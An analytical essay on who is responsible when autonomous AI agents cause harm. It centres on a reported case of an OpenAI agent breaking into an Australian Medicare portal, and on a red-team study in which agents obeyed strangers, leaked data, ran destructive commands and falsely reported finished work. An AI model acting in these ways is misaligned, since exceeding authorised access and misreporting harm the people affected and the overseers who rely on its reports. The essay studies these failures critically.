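The email came 83 days after the breach. Nobody seems to have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI knew for at least 29. The agency never noticed the intrusion itself. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed its earlier training and testing after another of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, a security researcher argues that the slow detection on both sides is the main lesson.

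OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, the company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a statement published 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised on the company's behalf to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned to report such incidents even when it has only partial information. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September, and Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach. This last detail comes from the Guardian by way of Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a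 less reliable source than the tabled documents.

### How well the four accounts fit

The problem of many hands describes the decisions inside OpenAI better than the dispute outside it. The published accounts do not say who chose the research questions, who let a model without the usual safeguards reach the live internet, or who decided that an email to a public inbox was enough. But Australia knew whom to ask, because one company had trained the model, set the task and run the agent. That would be much harder to work out if a shop rented an agent from one company that had built it on another company's model.

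The case is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. OpenAI probably could not have predicted that the agent would attack this particular server, but it could have restricted the agent's network access, as it has since done. Researchers had warned for years that a system may reach its goal in ways nobody intended. The gap also does not apply to the 29 days of silence, because people decided when to write to Australia.

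Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinctions are more helpful here, because the four kinds of responsibility came apart:

- Culpability is still unsettled. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigations of such break-ins to face an extremely high burden, since the systems acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack.
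- OpenAI met much of its moral accountability, though late. It could explain what the agent was looking for and roughly how it got in.
- Public accountability came through the inquiry, the tabled documents and an official review, although at first the government published only the review's recommendations.
- Active responsibility failed before the breach, when nobody was watching the agent closely enough, and again in August, when OpenAI chose to finish its investigation before telling the agency.

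The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not bring the wider implications to senior officials early enough.

Nobody became a moral crumple zone, perhaps because no individual was supervising the agent closely enough to take the blame. The security staff who checked the inbox once a day were the most likely to be blamed. That would have been unfair, because their daily check added about a day and a half to the delay, after OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to write. If an engineer had approved each of the agent's commands, that engineer would have been much more likely to be blamed.

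### Does the word "agent" hide people's choices?

Most accounts of the breach describe it as something an agent or a model did. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object to this way of talking in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). Engineers who call a program autonomous mean that it runs without a person stepping in, but the public tends to hear something closer to human free will. Johnson and Verdicchio call one result *sociotechnical blindness*, meaning that people overlook the humans who design a system, choose to use it and decide what it can access.

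*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) similarly objects to words such as "learning", "memory" and "trust", on the grounds that they bring assumptions from psychology about a continuous person with an inner life. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think this vocabulary made it harder to see other remedies, such as software that detects abnormal outputs, but they concede that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering. They also use the word "agent" freely, so their paper is weak support for dropping it.

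Their point about track records is more relevant to responsibility. A company may use an agent's past results to predict how it will perform under similar conditions, as engineers do with any software. But those results are not evidence of a good character that will hold up in new conditions. A manager who says an agent has "earned" access to the payments system has therefore made a decision about risk and should be able to defend it as one.

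Chan and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that recognising a system's agency shifts no responsibility away from people. This is logically sound, because knowing that a system chose its own means does not settle who should have limited those means. But they do not show that readers, voters and courts keep the two questions separate, which is an empirical matter.

The Medicare case is a rough test of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument. OpenAI's statement says the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The same events can be described with people as the subject. Staff at OpenAI gave an experimental model internet access and a question it could not easily answer, left out some of the usual safeguards, and took weeks to find out what it had done. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, but it is much easier to overlook when the model is the subject, which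 supports their argument.

The second version also leaves out that, as far as anyone knows, no employee picked the Medicare server or told the model to break in. Investigators need to know this, because a company deals with a malicious employee differently from an agent that keeps trying to answer a question. The word "agent" also did not protect OpenAI from criticism. Albanese used it and still blamed the company, and the inquiry wanted an explanation from its executives. That supports Chan and colleagues, although it is only one case, and a famous company is unusually easy to blame.

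If prosecutors have to prove that somebody intended the break-in, calling the agent a program will not help them prove it. It seems reasonable to keep the word "agent" and to ask, whenever a report says that an agent did something, who gave it the access it used.

### Agents that obey strangers

The Medicare agent worked for a single organisation, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that many people could instruct. Its results make it harder to say on whose behalf an agent acts.

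The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that deleted a Meta director's email. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with a memory, an email account and a place on a chat server. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Each had an *owner*, who configured it and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a *non-owner*. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally and tried to break them, for instance by impersonating people or hiding instructions in documents.

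The resulting paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent, in a conflict over keeping something confidential, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Several agents also made the false reports of finished work that Nannini and colleagues cite.

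In law and economics, the *principal* is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The owner was supposed to be the principal, but agents sometimes gave that role to whoever was talking to them, or to somebody posing as the owner. Shapira and colleagues warn that a displayed name is different from verified authority, but these agents did not reliably distinguish the two.

Suppose a non-owner persuades an agent to forward its owner's private messages. That person is culpable because they acted deliberately. But the owner had put an agent with unrestricted access into a shared chat, the model's provider had trained it to help whoever asks, and the developers of the surrounding software had relied on the model to determine whose instructions to follow. This is a problem of many hands, spread across separate organisations that cannot see each other's decisions. If the messages belonged to the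 owner's clients, the clients would probably blame the owner, who may have had no idea that the agent followed other people's instructions.

The study was designed to find failures and gave the agents unusually broad permissions, so its cases show what can happen but not how often it does. Some attacks failed, as when an agent refused to help forge an email. The agents were also less independent than the title suggests. They rarely used their ability to schedule work for themselves and kept asking for instructions even when told to act alone. They took most of their actions after a person had prompted them, though that person did not always have the right to ask for the action.

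### What overseers do in practice

One apparently simple solution is to make the person who supervises an agent answer for its mistakes. Whether that is fair depends on what supervisors are able to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents for professional work, 12 of them every day. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers supervised agents in four ways:

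- *A priori control:* they configured the agent before giving it a task.
- *Co-planning:* they worked out a plan with it before it started.
- *Real-time monitoring:* they watched it work and stepped in if necessary.
- *Post hoc review:* they examined the result.

Much of this oversight happens before the agent acts, while earlier research had mostly described oversight as reacting to an agent or checking its output. The developers had trouble reviewing the agents' code, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

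Approving a change because it passed the tests is an understandable shortcut but a risky one, because code can pass every test and still not work. A rule like matplotlib's requires a person to vouch for each change, but a developer who relies on the tests can vouch only that they passed. If the software later fails, the approval will carry that developer's name, and a manager looking for the responsible person will find them first. This is how a moral crumple zone forms. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied experienced people in well-resourced organisations, and they expect others to find the work harder.

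Overseers should sometimes answer for what an agent does, because a reviewer who knows that mistakes have no consequences has less reason to look for them. A fairer rule would hold each person responsible for what they control. The developer could answer for the permissions they set and for skipping checks they had time to make, while their manager could answer for the workload. If an agent writes 3,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer can read only 1,000, the manager has in effect decided that nobody will read the rest, even if all of it is formally approved.

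The evidence for this is early. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to talk about confidential projects. Interviews also cannot show how many errors the developers missed. A study that planted known faults in agents' work and counted how many the reviewers caught would give a much better idea of what an employer can fairly expect of reviewers.

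### Tracing an agent to its owner

Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer whom a coding agent attacked, at first could not find out who ran it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for such situations. An agent would carry a label showing that it is an AI system, and the label could also point to the person or company answerable for it. IMDA's rule that an organisation tie each agent to a person or department applies the same idea within a single organisation.

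Tracing an agent to its owner shows whom to ask about its actions, but not whether the owner did anything wrong. It works best when owners are willing to identify themselves. Someone who wants to harass a volunteer anonymously will not label their agent unless chat services, code libraries and other websites refuse unlabeled agents. Such a requirement would reduce privacy, and people sometimes have good reasons to act anonymously. A website could let a trusted company hold the owner's name and release it only after a serious complaint.

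An identifier would have helped little in the Medicare case, because Services Australia did not notice the intrusion and so had no suspicious request to trace. If it had noticed, it could have used a label added by OpenAI's network to find out whom to call in June. A label that the agent had to attach itself would be less reliable, since an agent that can run commands on a stranger's server may also be able to leave the label off.

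### Records of delegation

Knowing who owns an agent does not show what the owner allowed it to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the standards that websites already use for logins. The agent would carry a digitally signed record that identifies the user, the agent and the limits of its authority. A service would check the record before doing what the agent asks.

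Such records address the failure in *Agents of Chaos* more directly than identifiers do. If an email tool required the owner's signature before forwarding private messages, a stranger who persuaded the model still could not get the messages. After an incident in which one agent passed a job to a second and the second to a third, an investigator could also use the records to see who authorised each step and whether anyone handed over more authority than they had.

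A delegation record shows whether an action was authorised, not whether it was wise or harmless. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment had permission for every step it took. Records are also only as precise as the limits people write. A limit such as "Research public health spending" would not have stopped the Medicare agent, because the vulnerable server did not check for permission. The record would have made it easier to prove that the agent had exceeded its task, but OpenAI already admits that it did.

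### Liability rules

Liability rules determine who pays or faces punishment once the facts are known. Tucker quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive, who compares the AI companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. On this view, the owner is at fault for not locking the cage, even if they never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone.

Under the common law, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal, such as a tiger, is traditionally liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper secured it well. This is *strict liability*, which Nissenbaum recommended in 1996 for faulty consumer software. It avoids Matthias's problem because a victim can receive compensation without showing that anybody could have predicted the harm. But it would have given the company in the Medicare case little reason to prevent the break-in, because the company would have had to pay only for the direct damage,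 which was small.

Australia is considering something closer to Nelson's version. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one option is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This addresses the gap in culpability because prosecutors would not have to find an employee who wanted the break-in. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

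The phrase "reasonable steps" leaves a lot for courts to decide. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, the legal academic Michael Duffy expects it to be difficult to prove fault and to decide which harms were foreseeable. Ed Santow, another academic, thinks civil penalties will be more useful. He compares them to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. Santow's view seems right for most cases, because a regulator could act against poor monitoring before anything serious happened.

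Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. In an invented example, the fine for a break-in is $10 million, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering one that the company keeps quiet about. A company that reports it pays $10 million, while a silent one expects to pay only

0.1 × $10 million = $1 million.

If the law adds a fine *F* for concealment, silence costs more on average only when

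0.1 × ($10 million + *F*) > $10 million,

which means that *F* has to be above $90 million. A lower fine for companies that report promptly would reduce that figure. The problem is realistic, because Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. The government plans to require rapid notification and to give a new regulator the power to impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Of the proposals, this one deals most directly with the 29 days in which the company knew and the agency did not.

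The Australian plans are mainly about companies that develop advanced models. The person who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh probably did not develop one, so a "failure to prevent" offence of this kind would not apply to them. Existing defamation law might, but Shambaugh would first need the operator's name, and the operator has come forward only anonymously.
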